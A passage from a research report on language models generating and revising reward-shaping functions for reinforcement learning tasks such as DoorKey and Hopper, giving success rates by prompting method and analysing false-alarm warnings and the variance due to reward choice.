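| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Generated once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
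| Revised using success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the list of common faults, which was the same for every reward. The further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance. When the first prompt already contained the list and a full description of the environment, revision had no statistically clear benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models.

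Some of the warnings were also false alarms. In a test with only three runs, turning off the warning about high reward and low success raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The tasks with simulated running and hopping robots have no success criterion, so the program always recorded a success rate of 0. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

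A valid potential can also fail this check, because a robot that falls over far from its goal can still receive a positive shaping return. Adding Φ(s₀) to the discounted shaping return of each terminated episode makes the total 0 and avoids this false positive.

The study also trained PPO on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds. In DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in results, so a poor result there usually meant the reward was poor. On Hopper it accounted for only about 7%, though both estimates are uncertain. Training time mattered more on Hopper, where the average return without any generated reward rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600.
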